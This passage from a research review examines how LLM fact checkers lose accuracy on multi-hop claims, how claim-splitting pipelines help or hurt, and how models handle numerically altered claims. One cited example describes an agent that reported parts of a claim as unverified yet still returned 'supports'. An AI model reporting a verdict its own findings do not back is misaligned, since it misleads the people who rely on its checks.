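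Every model in the table does worse with each added hop. The claim-splitting systems in the same experiment also score lower on HoVer at four hops than at two. The size of the drop varies. GPT-4o-mini loses 3.6 points on HoVer and 8.0 on EX-FEVER when claims go from two hops to three. Qwen3 loses under 2 points on HoVer from two hops to three, and almost 15 from three to four.

HoVer's development set is balanced, so macro-F1 is roughly comparable to accuracy if a model's errors are not too one-sided. To compare these declines with the formula, the table below uses each model's two-hop score to calculate p, then uses p to predict the model's other scores.

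| Model | p implied by the two-hop score | 3 hops: predicted | 3 hops: actual | 4 hops: predicted | 4 hops: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 | 0.72 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 59.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.53 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 0.69 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 61.5 | 51.7 |

The formula fits FLAN-T5 well. GPT-4o-mini's score falls more slowly than the formula predicts, perhaps because many of its errors are unrelated to the number of hops. A success rate of 0.73 per hop is low for a model given the right passages, so some of its two-hop errors probably have other causes, such as an overlooked detail or a doubtful label. Such errors would lower the score at every hop count without making the decline steeper.

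Qwen3 does not follow the formula in either direction. Its four-hop score may be due to it starting to favour one verdict, which lowers macro-F1 more than accuracy. The published scores don't separate q1 from q0, so they can't show whether this happened or whether longer claims led to more false support or more false rejection.

### Larger models with less evidence

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 larger models, all available by mid-2025, on 400 claims drawn equally from HoVer and FEVEROUS. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 66.5%, followed by o3 at 65.0% and GPT-4.1 at 64.3%. Claude Opus 4 (44.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (34.7%) both scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two permitted labels.

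These scores show little about the effect of hops because they pool all the claims. They are also low because the models had limited evidence, which has little to do with reasoning. Instead of gold evidence, the models received the title and short preview text of the top Google result for the whole claim. Each model split the claim into parts, listed facts that might help to verify it, and gave a verdict. A single preview is unlikely to cover a claim that draws on several Wikipedia pages.

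Under the prompt, the models also had to treat a claim as incorrect if any part of it was contradicted or unsupported. With so little evidence, a model that followed this rule strictly would reject many true claims, and would reject more as the number of parts grew. This may explain some of the lowest scores. GPT-4o scored 51.0% here, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 74.1 on HoVer with gold evidence. The claims and measures differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is much larger than the 8 points that GPT-4o-mini lost between two and four hops.

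Lin and colleagues also took the 85 claims that every model had judged correctly and had an LLM reverse their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some fall was inevitable because they had selected only claims with no errors. But the reversed claims kept much the same subject matter, so a model that judges a linked claim correctly may still misjudge its opposite.

### Newer models on linked questions

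Several studies have measured newer models on multi-hop question answering. Like claim verification, this task requires finding and combining facts, but the scores don't transfer directly. A model answering an open question has to produce a name, number or decision, which it will rarely get right by luck. A fact checker judges a finished statement, so it has a good chance of guessing the label and can sometimes refute the statement from one detail. However, it can also accept a statement merely because most of it looks familiar, an error that is less likely when the model must supply the answer.

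#### An audit with financial documents

For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a collection of synthetic finance and insurance documents and 41 questions about them. Answering might involve finding three things in documents that do not refer to each other: which version of a fund's rules applied on a given date, the clause that limits the size of a holding, and the fund's current value. Six models answered each question three times, using tools to search and read the files. They had only the documents that contained the answer in the "clean" condition and the whole collection in the "buried" condition.

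The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages are simple means of the six models' scores.

| Model and condition | 2 hops (8 questions) | 3 hops (9) | 4 hops (17) | 5 hops (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 100 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 100 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, clean | 100 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, buried | 91.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
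| Average of six models, clean | 100 | 92.5 | 84.5 | 66.3 |
| Average of six models, buried | 97.2 | 79.7 | 70.5 | 57.2 |

The other four models were Claude Fable 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2. All six models did worse at five hops than at two in both conditions, but accuracy did not always fall with each added hop. For example, Fable 5's score rose from 68.0% at four hops to 71.4% at five when the evidence was buried.

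The five-hop scores come from only seven questions, so each question is worth 14 percentage points. The perfect two-hop scores are also weak evidence, because a model that got each hop right 93% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of answering all eight two-hop questions correctly. The scores are therefore better evidence of a general decline than of its exact size.

The hop counts are also labels that Sánchez assigned when designing the questions. None of the prompts lists the steps for the model, but some questions labeled five-hop may still have a shorter route to the answer.

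The grading software also marked some correct answers wrong because they did not match the expected wording. Adding equivalent dates, abbreviations and company names to the accepted answers changed 46 results, all from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions conflicted with their source documents, and a third required a detail it had not asked for. If these faults were concentrated in the questions with more hops, they explain part of the apparent drop in accuracy.

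With the two defective questions removed, burying the evidence clearly lowered accuracy for only two of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other differences could be due to chance.

#### Where a four-hop chain breaks

Comparing long questions with short ones doesn't show which step went wrong. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 967 four-hop questions, each divided into single steps. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate 35, and arrive at Fine Gael. Every question includes at least one mathematical step, and in the version described here the model chooses from four answers.

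GPT-5.4 got 86%, 87%, 85% and 66% of the first, second, third and fourth steps right when it answered directly. When instructed to reason step by step first, it got 94%, 96%, 93% and 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also did about equally well on the first three steps and much worse on the fourth.

Errors carried forward explain only a small part of this drop. Averaged across models that answered directly, the error rate on the fourth and last step was 33.0% when the models had to build on their own earlier answers, and 4.7 points lower when they received the correct ones. Most of the difficulty was therefore in that step. In the *Candida* example, it requires a subtraction and knowledge of when Irish parties were founded, whereas the second step asks only for Shaw's nationality.

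Joining the steps introduces further errors. Gu and colleagues looked at questions where a model had answered all four steps correctly when asked each one separately. According to the chain formula, the model should get nearly all of these questions right, but models that answered directly got only about 60% right. Step-by-step reasoning added 21.9 points on these questions. It didn't help when a model had failed three of the four steps, since reasoning can't replace facts that the model doesn't know.

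This last limitation should matter less to a fact checker that is given gold evidence, because it can read the facts instead of recalling them. It may still have trouble joining them, which could help explain why models that give an immediate verdict do badly on four-hop claims, although *Omanic* does not test this.

#### A study that found little decline

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 971 chemistry questions that needed one to four hops. One question describes a substance made from carbon dioxide and asks for a process that uses the substance. The model must identify the substance as formic acid, then find that carbonylation reactions use it. The models answered once from memory and once with the relevant passages in the prompt.

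When given the passages, models that reasoned before answering were about equally accurate on two-, three- and four-hop questions, and slightly more accurate on single-hop ones. They wrote more reasoning as the number of hops grew, which may have kept their accuracy up. Models that answered immediately also did better on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones. When models answered from memory, accuracy fell as hops were added, although those that answered immediately showed no apparent advantage on single-hop questions.

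Supplying the passages affected accuracy far more than the number of hops did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning rose from 45.7% without the passages to 84.4% with them, and GPT-4o rose from 40.3% to 68.8%. Even with everything it needed in the prompt, the best model missed about 16% of the questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

The flat result may be partly due to how Khodadad and colleagues built the test. They discarded every question that all the models got wrong, to avoid ambiguous ones. If questions with three or four hops were discarded more often, this would have hidden some of the decline. The passages were also short, adding roughly 1,400 to 1,700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to the prompt on average. In Sánchez's audit, by contrast, the models had to open files and find the relevant lines even in the clean condition, so they had more chances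 to fail as the number of documents grew.

### What else changes with the number of hops

Four-hop claims usually differ from two-hop claims in more than the number of hops. In HoVer, replacing a name with a description adds a hop, but it also makes the claim longer and more complicated and gives the checker more evidence to read. A model that struggles with long sentences would therefore show the same drop in scores as one that struggles to combine facts.

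Each description also adds details that could be false. For example, "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" helps the checker find the film, but it also asserts a year, a country and a genre. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an LLM replaces this description with the title *War Dogs*. This makes the rest of the claim easier to check, but it removes the false release year, which was the only detail that would have refuted the claim.

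Extra details affect true and false claims differently. A checker must confirm every detail to support a claim, so each added detail gives an overstrict checker another chance to reject a true one. When a claim contains one error, the checker has to find it among more correct details. Checkers often treat overlapping words as support, so a long claim with one wrong part could be especially easy to accept. Whether extra hops lead mainly to false rejection or to false support depends on which tendency is stronger in a given model.

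Distracting text often increases as well. Gold evidence limits this problem, but a system that searches for several pages will also retrieve more irrelevant ones. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) examined 1,080 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The most persistent fault was using more documents than the question required. This was most common on HotpotQA, a dataset that mixes relevant paragraphs with distracting ones.

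Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed high despite the extra steps. On MuSiQue, another dataset, DeepSeek-R1 gave many correct answers with reasoning chains that contained missing, wrong or unnecessary steps. Accuracy can therefore overstate how often a model follows the intended chain. A fact checker that chooses between two labels has even more chances to reach the right one through faulty reasoning.

Finally, a checker can sometimes reach the verdict without the whole chain. In HoVer's three-hop claim about the 1997 Rookie of the Year, the driver races a Ford Fusion introduced for model year 2006. If the claim gave the year as 2009, a checker could refute it from the page about the car alone, without identifying the driver, but the claim would still count as three-hop in HoVer. Such shortcuts make the measured decline in accuracy smaller than it would be if checkers had to link every fact.

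### When one hop is missing

The chain formula also applies to search. If a system finds each necessary page with probability 0.9, it finds both pages for 81% of two-hop claims but all four pages for only 66% of four-hop claims. Claims with more hops are therefore more likely to reach the checker with evidence missing. When that happens, the right answer is NEI unless the remaining evidence refutes the claim.

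Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested whether verifiers recognise such a gap. They removed one of the facts needed to check each HoVer claim, then compared two ways of training a verifier to answer NEI. One used NEI examples that contained a placeholder, such as a fixed marker for "no evidence", instead of real text. The other used NEI examples with a missing hop, like those in the test.

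| NEI examples used in training | Missing-hop claims correctly labelled NEI | Missing-hop claims labelled supported |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% | 43.1% |
| Missing hop | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The verifier trained on placeholders had learned to detect an empty evidence field. It scored perfectly on tests with the same placeholders but never answered "not enough information" (NEI) when given real text with a fact missing. In one case, it gave a 98% probability of "supported" to a claim about which competitions rugby player Brett Herron's team plays in, even though one of the supporting facts was missing.

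The 43.1% is the weaker kind of false support, since the remaining evidence is supposed to leave the claim open. It also doesn't show a general lean towards support, because the verifier never answers NEI and so must have called the other claims refuted.

Qiu and colleagues describe the missing-hop items as candidates, because nobody checked that the remaining evidence left each claim unsettled. After a fact is removed, another sentence may still contain the same information, or the remaining evidence may contradict another part of the claim. In either case, the verdict that counted as an error would be correct. Two annotators checked 250 insufficient-evidence examples that the same researchers had built from SciFact, and found that the evidence supported 5.6% of the claims and refuted 5.2%. The rate for the HoVer items could be higher or lower.

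The result also depends on training, so it does not describe LLM fact checkers in general. The same researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 54 annotator-checked scientific claims with related but insufficient evidence. With a prompt alone, the model labelled 96.3% of them NEI, partly because it overused that label. After fine-tuning on placeholder examples, it labelled only 1.1% NEI. After fine-tuning on realistic examples, in which the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it, the model labelled 90.0% NEI and also got better at identifying refuted claims.

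## Does splitting a claim into parts reduce errors or add new ones?

Splitting a claim into parts, or decomposition, helps when the parts are much easier to check than the whole and each comes with the right evidence. Otherwise it tends to add errors, because the system can make mistakes when it writes the parts, checks them, or combines the results. On four-hop HoVer claims, two of five splitting systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini scored lower than the same model did when it read the whole claim at once.

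### From one claim to several

In *BiDeV*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) work through the claim that Charles Russell directed a 1994 superhero fantasy film, and that the host of the show VJ Logan won had a part in it. The claim names neither the film, the show nor the host. Their system, also called BiDeV, handles it in four steps:

1. It resolves the indirect names. It asks which 1994 superhero fantasy film Russell directed, finds *The Mask* in the evidence, and writes the title into the claim. Two more rounds produce the show, *America's Most Smartest Model*, and its host, Ben Stein.
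2. It splits the rewritten claim into four short ones: Russell directed *The Mask*, a 1994 superhero fantasy film; Stein had a part in *The Mask*; Stein hosted the show; and VJ Logan won it. Other systems write questions here instead, such as "Did Ben Stein have a part in *The Mask*?"
3. It checks each part against the evidence, after filtering out irrelevant paragraphs. All four parts turn out to be true.
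4. It combines the results. The claim counts as supported only if every part does, so the verdict is "supported", which is correct.

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* introduced an earlier system, ProgramFC, in 2023. It writes these steps as a short computer program. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program checks whether Cameron was born there, finds out who directed the film, checks whether that person was born there, and accepts the claim only if both checks succeed. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produced the programs, and the much smaller FLAN-T5 answered the questions. On four-hop HoVer claims with gold evidence, a majority vote over five programs reached a macro-F1 of 66.8, compared with 58.1 for FLAN-T5 checking the whole claim at once. The gain on two-hop claims was only 2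 points.

Writing a correct program was harder for claims with more hops. Annotators examined 100 of ProgramFC's wrong verdicts at each hop count and attributed 29% of them to faulty programs at two hops, 38% at three and 77% at four. When Liu and colleagues ran ProgramFC on the VJ Logan claim, it generated the question "Who won the show VJ Logan?", as if VJ Logan were the name of a show, and refuted a true claim.

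ReflectFact (Zhao et al., 2026) follows much the same steps as BiDeV but adds two checks. If the model gives the same answer with and without the evidence, it may be answering from memory, so the system makes it answer again and quote the supporting passage. The system also has the model review its output after each reasoning step, reminding it that the step is part of a fact-check. If the model finds an inconsistency, it redoes the step. An LLM then decides the verdict from the rewritten claim and the answers, without a fixed rule for combining them.

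### What the all-parts rule does to errors

Suppose a claim has k parts. The checker labels a true part supported with probability q1 and declines to support a false part with probability q0, and its errors on different parts are independent. If the claim counts as supported only when every part does, then

P(accept a true claim) = q1^k

P(accept a claim with one false part) = (1 − q0) × q1^(k−1)

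To accept the false claim, the checker has to miss the false part and also accept all the others. With q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.8, the error rates are:

| Parts | False rejection of a true claim | False support of a claim with one false part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 14.0% |

With four parts, false rejection nearly quadruples, while false support falls by only 3 points. Each extra part gives the checker another chance to reject a true claim, but only one check tests the false part of a false claim. False support falls only because the checker sometimes rejects a false claim after wrongly rejecting one of its true parts.

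The first row also applies to a checker that reads the whole claim at once with the same q1 and q0. Splitting the claim into four parts lowers balanced accuracy from 87.5% to 82.2%. Splitting improves accuracy only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. To wrongly reject only 5% of true claims when each is split into four parts, the checker would have to accept 98.7% of true parts.

The rule works much better on claims with several false parts. If two of the four parts are false, false support drops to 3.6%, because the checker has to miss both. As with hops, false rejection rises less when the checker's errors cluster on the same claims.

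If the system uses a more forgiving rule and accepts a four-part claim when at least three parts pass, false rejection falls to 1.4%, but the system accepts 88% of claims with one false part.

### When splitting hides the falsehood

Parts of a claim can be lost before they reach the checker, but the formulas assume that they all arrive. In the *War Dogs* example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent that replaced the film's description with its title also removed the incorrect release year. The agent was following its instructions to find the film, and a description with one wrong detail can still lead to the right film. The system will then accept the false claim even if every later step works perfectly.

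Such omissions matter even when they are rare. If a system drops the only false part of a four-part claim, only the three true parts remain, and it accepts the claim 86% of the time instead of 17%. With the values above, dropping the false part from just over 4% of false claims would bring false support back to the original 20%.

One safeguard is to keep the description next to the name. In the VJ Logan example, BiDeV kept "a 1994 superhero fantasy film" beside *The Mask* in the claim and checked it as part of the first short claim. ReflectFact prompts the model to replace both the entity and its description, so it relies on the later re-examination to catch a lost detail.

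A system can also overlook part of a claim without rewriting anything. *Trification* (Barik, Shou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that searched step by step for evidence on a long claim about Donald Trump's court cases and fines. The agent reported that several parts remained unverified but still answered "supports". The paper's own system lists all the checks at the start and records which ones depend on others. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a related error, in which the splitter fails to divide a statement with several parts and the checker accepts it on partial evidence.

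Splitting a claim can also introduce unrelated material. Sun and colleagues describe a claim involving the performer Jack Duarte for which BiDeV found the right band. It then added an unrelated name, "Coca-Cola Popstars", while splitting the claim and reached the wrong verdict.

### Results with the same base model

Zhao and colleagues ran five claim-splitting systems on GPT-4o-mini, with gold evidence and no web access. HiSS (2023) splits a claim into parts and checks each one. Factcheck-GPT, from *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), is a more detailed pipeline of the same kind, and StepByStepFV (2025) was designed for medical claims. The table shows macro-F1 scores on HoVer as percentages.

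| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no splitting | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| HiSS | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.3 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| StepByStepFV | 77.9 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| BiDeV | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| ReflectFact without the check for answers from memory | 82.7 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| ReflectFact without re-examining its reasoning | 80.7 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

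HiSS and Factcheck-GPT did worse at every hop count than a model that checked claims without splitting them. BiDeV's lead of one point at four hops could be chance, since the test has only 1,039 four-hop claims. ReflectFact's lead of almost 5 points is more convincing. Without the re-examination step, ReflectFact scores about the same as BiDeV, so most of its advantage seems to come from that step, which corrects earlier mistakes.

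Splitting claims did not reduce the drop in scores as hops increased. ReflectFact lost 9.6 points between two and four hops, compared with 7.8 for the model that did not split claims, and its largest gain over that model was at two hops. The scores don't show whether splitting caused more true claims to be rejected.

On EX-FEVER, all five systems beat the model given unsplit claims, at both two and three hops. Even HiSS gained 2 to 3 points there, though it lost 8 points on HoVer's three-hop claims. So the effect of a splitting method depends on the claims as well as the model.

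Zhao and colleagues also read 40 of ReflectFact's errors. By their percentages, 4 arose while the system resolved indirect names, 33 while it wrote and answered sub-questions, and 3 while it combined the answers. They attribute 24 of the 33 to the LLM making something up. They also call the three groups logical mistakes, hallucinations and omissions, but the breakdown makes more sense by stage. They add that splitting can lose connections between distant parts of a claim.

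The method used to split a claim can matter more than splitting itself. Liu and colleagues tested this for their system, BiDeV, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite and split claims and FLAN-T5 to check them. On four-hop claims with gold evidence, checking the rewritten claim whole scored 63.4, and simple splitting raised this to 65.6. BiDeV's own splitting method, which also replaces pronouns and turns comparisons into separate facts, reached 70.6. When the system had to find its own evidence, simple splitting added less than a point at any hop count.

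A system that doesn't split claims can do just as well if it cleans up the evidence. Sun and colleagues built one that searches for each name in the claim, condenses the results into a short relevant paragraph, and reconsiders low-confidence verdicts. With retrieved evidence and the same base model, DeepSeek-Coder, it scored 61.0 on four-hop claims, against 58.9 for BiDeV and 56.4 for ProgramFC. ProgramFC scored slightly higher on two-hop claims. Without the condensing step, the system's four-hop score fell to 57.5, below BiDeV's, so most of its advantage came from better evidence.

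### When splitting helps and when it harms

*MiniCheck* tested the all-parts rule most directly. It divided claims into two to four facts each and required the document to support all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the results for small specialised checkers were mixed. According to the derivation, performance should have fallen if the parts were as hard to judge as the whole claims. The parts were probably easier, by about enough to offset the loss from the stricter rule. Splitting the claims multiplied running time and expense by two to four.

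Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared weak and strong checkers on the same claims. They describe the effect of splitting as

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the checker's accuracy at a given level of complexity, e is the chance that a single search misleads it, and E is the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the searches. A weak checker has more to gain from simpler statements. A strong one already handles the whole claim fairly well, so the extra errors can outweigh the benefit.

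Their results on single claims from Wikipedia mostly fit this account. AlignScore, the weaker checker, rose from 54.8% balanced accuracy to 56.9% when claims were split into an average of 3.9 parts. With the same parts, MiniCheck-7B fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. A coarser split of 3.1 parts lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by only about 3 points. But a third method produced 2.6 parts per claim and lowered it by 5 points, so the number of parts doesn't fully explain the drop. That method keeps only statements it classifies as verifiable, and Hu and colleagues found that it tends to leave out context.

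They combined the parts' scores using a harmonic mean, which gives nearly the same result as the all-parts rule when one part clearly fails. If three parts score 0.95 and the fourth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.30, below the 0.5 needed to accept the claim. If the fourth scores 0.4, the mean is 0.71 and the claim passes. This should reduce false rejections when a true part scores slightly too low, but it also accepts claims in which a false part gets a middling score.

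Longer texts gained more from splitting, but the gain shrank when they were split into too many parts. Hu and colleagues joined sentences from a chatbot's answers into texts of one to nine sentences and split each text into a set number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall for Qwen3-30B-A3B on EX-FEVER as the model's chains of reasoning grew longer.

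*CREDENCE* (2026) also found that splitting claims too finely lowered accuracy. On five datasets, with Qwen3-8B as the base model, fact checking was 1 to 22 points more accurate with its splitter than with the finer-grained FActScore method. Splitting helped most on SciFact. In one case, the checker reached the right verdict on a claim about brain cells only after it checked the direction of the effect separately.

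#### The evidence for each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, separated the effect of splitting claims from that of the evidence. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims under different conditions.

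| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and its evidence, no splitting | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct labels, full evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct labels, matched evidence for each | 62.7 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, matched evidence for each | 59.6 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, full evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, where nobody marks the relevant sentences in advance, and it shows that splitting lowered the score by 13 points. The model had correctly labelled only 55% of the parts as true or false. If those errors were independent, it would get all three parts of a typical claim right only about 17% of the time. Even when given the correct label for every part, the model scored just 62.7, so it also had trouble combining the parts into a verdict. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, it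 received the parts without labels or matched evidence, and its macro-F1 fell from 75.5 to 68.8.

Akhter and colleagues argue that labelling a doubtful part of a claim "unverified" does less damage than giving it a wrong label. Their evidence comes from a second, weaker model, which labelled 35% of the parts unverified, compared with 16% for Qwen3. Although the weaker model was much worse at labelling parts, using its labels with matched evidence gave a final score of 58.4, close to the 59.6 with Qwen3's labels. The weaker model's results varied by about 12 points between runs, so this support is only tentative.

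#### True claims under closer questioning

*Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, partly supports the prediction that splitting mainly harms true claims. Chungkham tested four models on QuanTemp's numerical claims, with and without a list of sub-questions in the prompt, and measured F1 for each label.

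| Model | True | False | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2 → 31.7 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 30.6 → 38.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.3 → 41.9 | 72.6 → 71.9 | 3.2 → 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.8 → 60.2 | 28.8 → 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 43.3 → 37.0 | 79.2 → 79.7 | 31.4 → 40.0 |

Both Llama models got worse on true claims and changed little on false ones, as the derivation predicts, but the other two models didn't follow this pattern. The test is indirect because each model gave a single verdict after reading the questions and didn't have to apply the all-parts rule. F1 also depends on how many other claims the model labels as true, so it isn't the same as q1.

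Chungkham read 40 of Llama 3.1's errors on true claims and traced 24 to sub-questions that made the model too strict. One claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. Without sub-questions, the model correctly labeled the claim true. With them, it also checked whether the cut took effect, found no answer, and labeled the claim conflicting. The claim was only about what the budget proposed, so the model had added a requirement. This differs from the derivation, in which the checker misjudges a real part of the claim.

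Results differ on whether splitting numerical claims improves verdicts. In 2024, V and colleagues found that it did on QuanTemp, mostly for conflicting claims, and attributed the gain to better evidence searches for partly correct claims. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered performance because some sub-questions drew the model towards side issues. That system already generated several lines of reasoning covering different aspects of each claim, so splitting had less to add.

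#### Splitting selectively

If splitting helps some claims and harms others, a system could decide case by case. Chungkham trained a classifier to choose which claims to split. It raised Llama 3.1's macro-F1 from 46.2 without splitting to 47.7, while splitting every claim lowered it to 45.1. Splitting only the claims whose correct label was "conflicting" would have given 52.9, but a system doesn't know the label in advance. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to decide how finely to split, since confidence rose and fell with accuracy across several datasets and checkers.

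Another approach is to correct the parts before checking them. Hu and colleagues had a model check its own split for omissions, ambiguity, needless fragments and changes of meaning, then revise it. On chatbot answers about world knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% balanced accuracy without splitting and 57.9% with FActScore's fine-grained parts. After the revision it scored 67.0%, so most of the harm had come from badly written parts that revision could fix.

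## Can a checker notice that a number is wrong, and can it be trained to?

Strong models usually notice a plainly wrong number when they have the right evidence, and small models can learn to. GPT-5.4 Pro, no longer OpenAI's newest model, rejected about 90% of claims that had been made false by changing a number. Training on altered claims raised this rate from 81% to 97% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. However, the trained model did worse than before on a test that changed the evidence instead of the claim.

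### Six ways to edit a number

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested whether models notice when a number in a true claim is changed but the evidence stays the same. Each model received real claims from QuanTemp, excluding those labelled "conflicting", along with their gold evidence, and had to answer "true" or "false" for each. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and trained small models to do better.

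QuanTemp's gold evidence consists of the paragraphs in which professional fact-checkers justified their verdict on the original claim, as V and colleagues describe. Aarnes and Setty removed the summaries that state the verdict, but the rest of the text still discusses the original claim and sometimes quotes it. In the 2026 test set, half of these texts are longer than 535 words. A checker that bases its verdict on the gist of such a text will accept the altered claim too.

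The table shows the six edits, with examples from the 2026 paper. The last two columns count the true claims that each edit made false.

| Edit | Original wording | Version that stays true | Version labelled false | Made false, 2025 | Made false, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits to words) | fell to 3.5% | three point five percent | thirty-five percent | 213 | 216 |
| Approximation | matched 50 years | about 50 years | about 5 years | 170 | 139 |
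| Range | over 30 million filed | over 25–35 million | over 10–15 million | 188 | 190 |
| Random replacement | fell by 12 points | none | fell by 47 points | 213 | 216 |
| Negation | quarterly earnings was 5% | none | -5% | 51 | 52 |
| Masking | rate of 3.5% | none | rate of #### | 213 | 216 |

Some of these changes are much larger than others. In *NumPert*, the false numeration edit raised the value by 10% before writing it in words, so $12,000 became "thirteen thousand, two hundred dollars". The false approximation edit multiplied the value by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and rounded the result. Random replacement kept only the number of digits.

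Aarnes and Setty also edited the numbers in claims that were already false, and these claims stayed false. GPT-5.4 Pro labelled 96% of them correctly, but a checker can do that without using the new number. Aarnes and Setty did not turn any false claims into true ones, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting the number may not be enough.

### Results on true claims made false

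The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts when the prompt contains no worked examples. The correct verdict for every edited claim is "false". The last column averages the scores on the four edits that state an ordinary wrong value, weighted by the number of claims.

| Model | Unedited true claims | Numeration | Approximation | Range | Random | Negation | Masking | First four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
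| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026 test) | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 39 | 17 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B (2026 test) | 86 | 70 | 85 | 82 | 87 | 27 | 9 | 81 |
| GPT-5 (2025 test) | 76 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 33 | 20 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025 test) | 83 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 55 | 26 | 92 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning (2025 test) | 86 | 78 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 34 | 12 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2025 test) | 87 | 69 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 63 | 11 | 82 |
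| GPT-4o-mini (2025 test) | 85 | 57 | 68 | 75 | 79 | 25 | 11 | 70 |

Numeration is the hardest of the four ordinary edits for every model in the table. This may be because the edit changes the value only slightly and also switches digits to words. The negation scores are based on about 50 claims, so each has a margin of error of roughly ±13 points.

GPT-5.4 Pro did better on claims with ordinary wrong values than on the unedited true claims. It called 22% of the true claims false, and a checker that leans this way gets some altered claims right without noticing the change, so the higher score doesn't show that the edits helped it. We can estimate how often an edit changed its verdict if we assume it never accepts an altered claim whose original it would have rejected. It accepted 78% of the originals and about 10% of the claims after an ordinary edit, so it changed its verdict on roughly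 88% of the claims it had accepted. The same calculation gives 64% for GPT-4o-mini.

The versions that stay true show this problem more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93% of the false ranges but accepted only 44% of the true ones, which contained the correct value. GPT-4o-mini rejected 75% of the false ranges and accepted 80% of the true ones. Gemini looks much better on the false ranges alone, but its balanced accuracy is about 69%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 Pro did well on both, rejecting 93% of the false ranges and accepting 82% of the true ones.

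### Are the masked and negated claims really false?

The 2026 paper reports an average of 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the altered claims, though this figure appears to include the unedited claims as well. The average over the six edits alone is 72 to 73%. Masked and negated claims make up about a quarter of the altered claims but account for nearly three-quarters of the model's errors. Without them, its average is 90.3%. It is unclear whether the model's verdicts on masked and negated claims are really errors.

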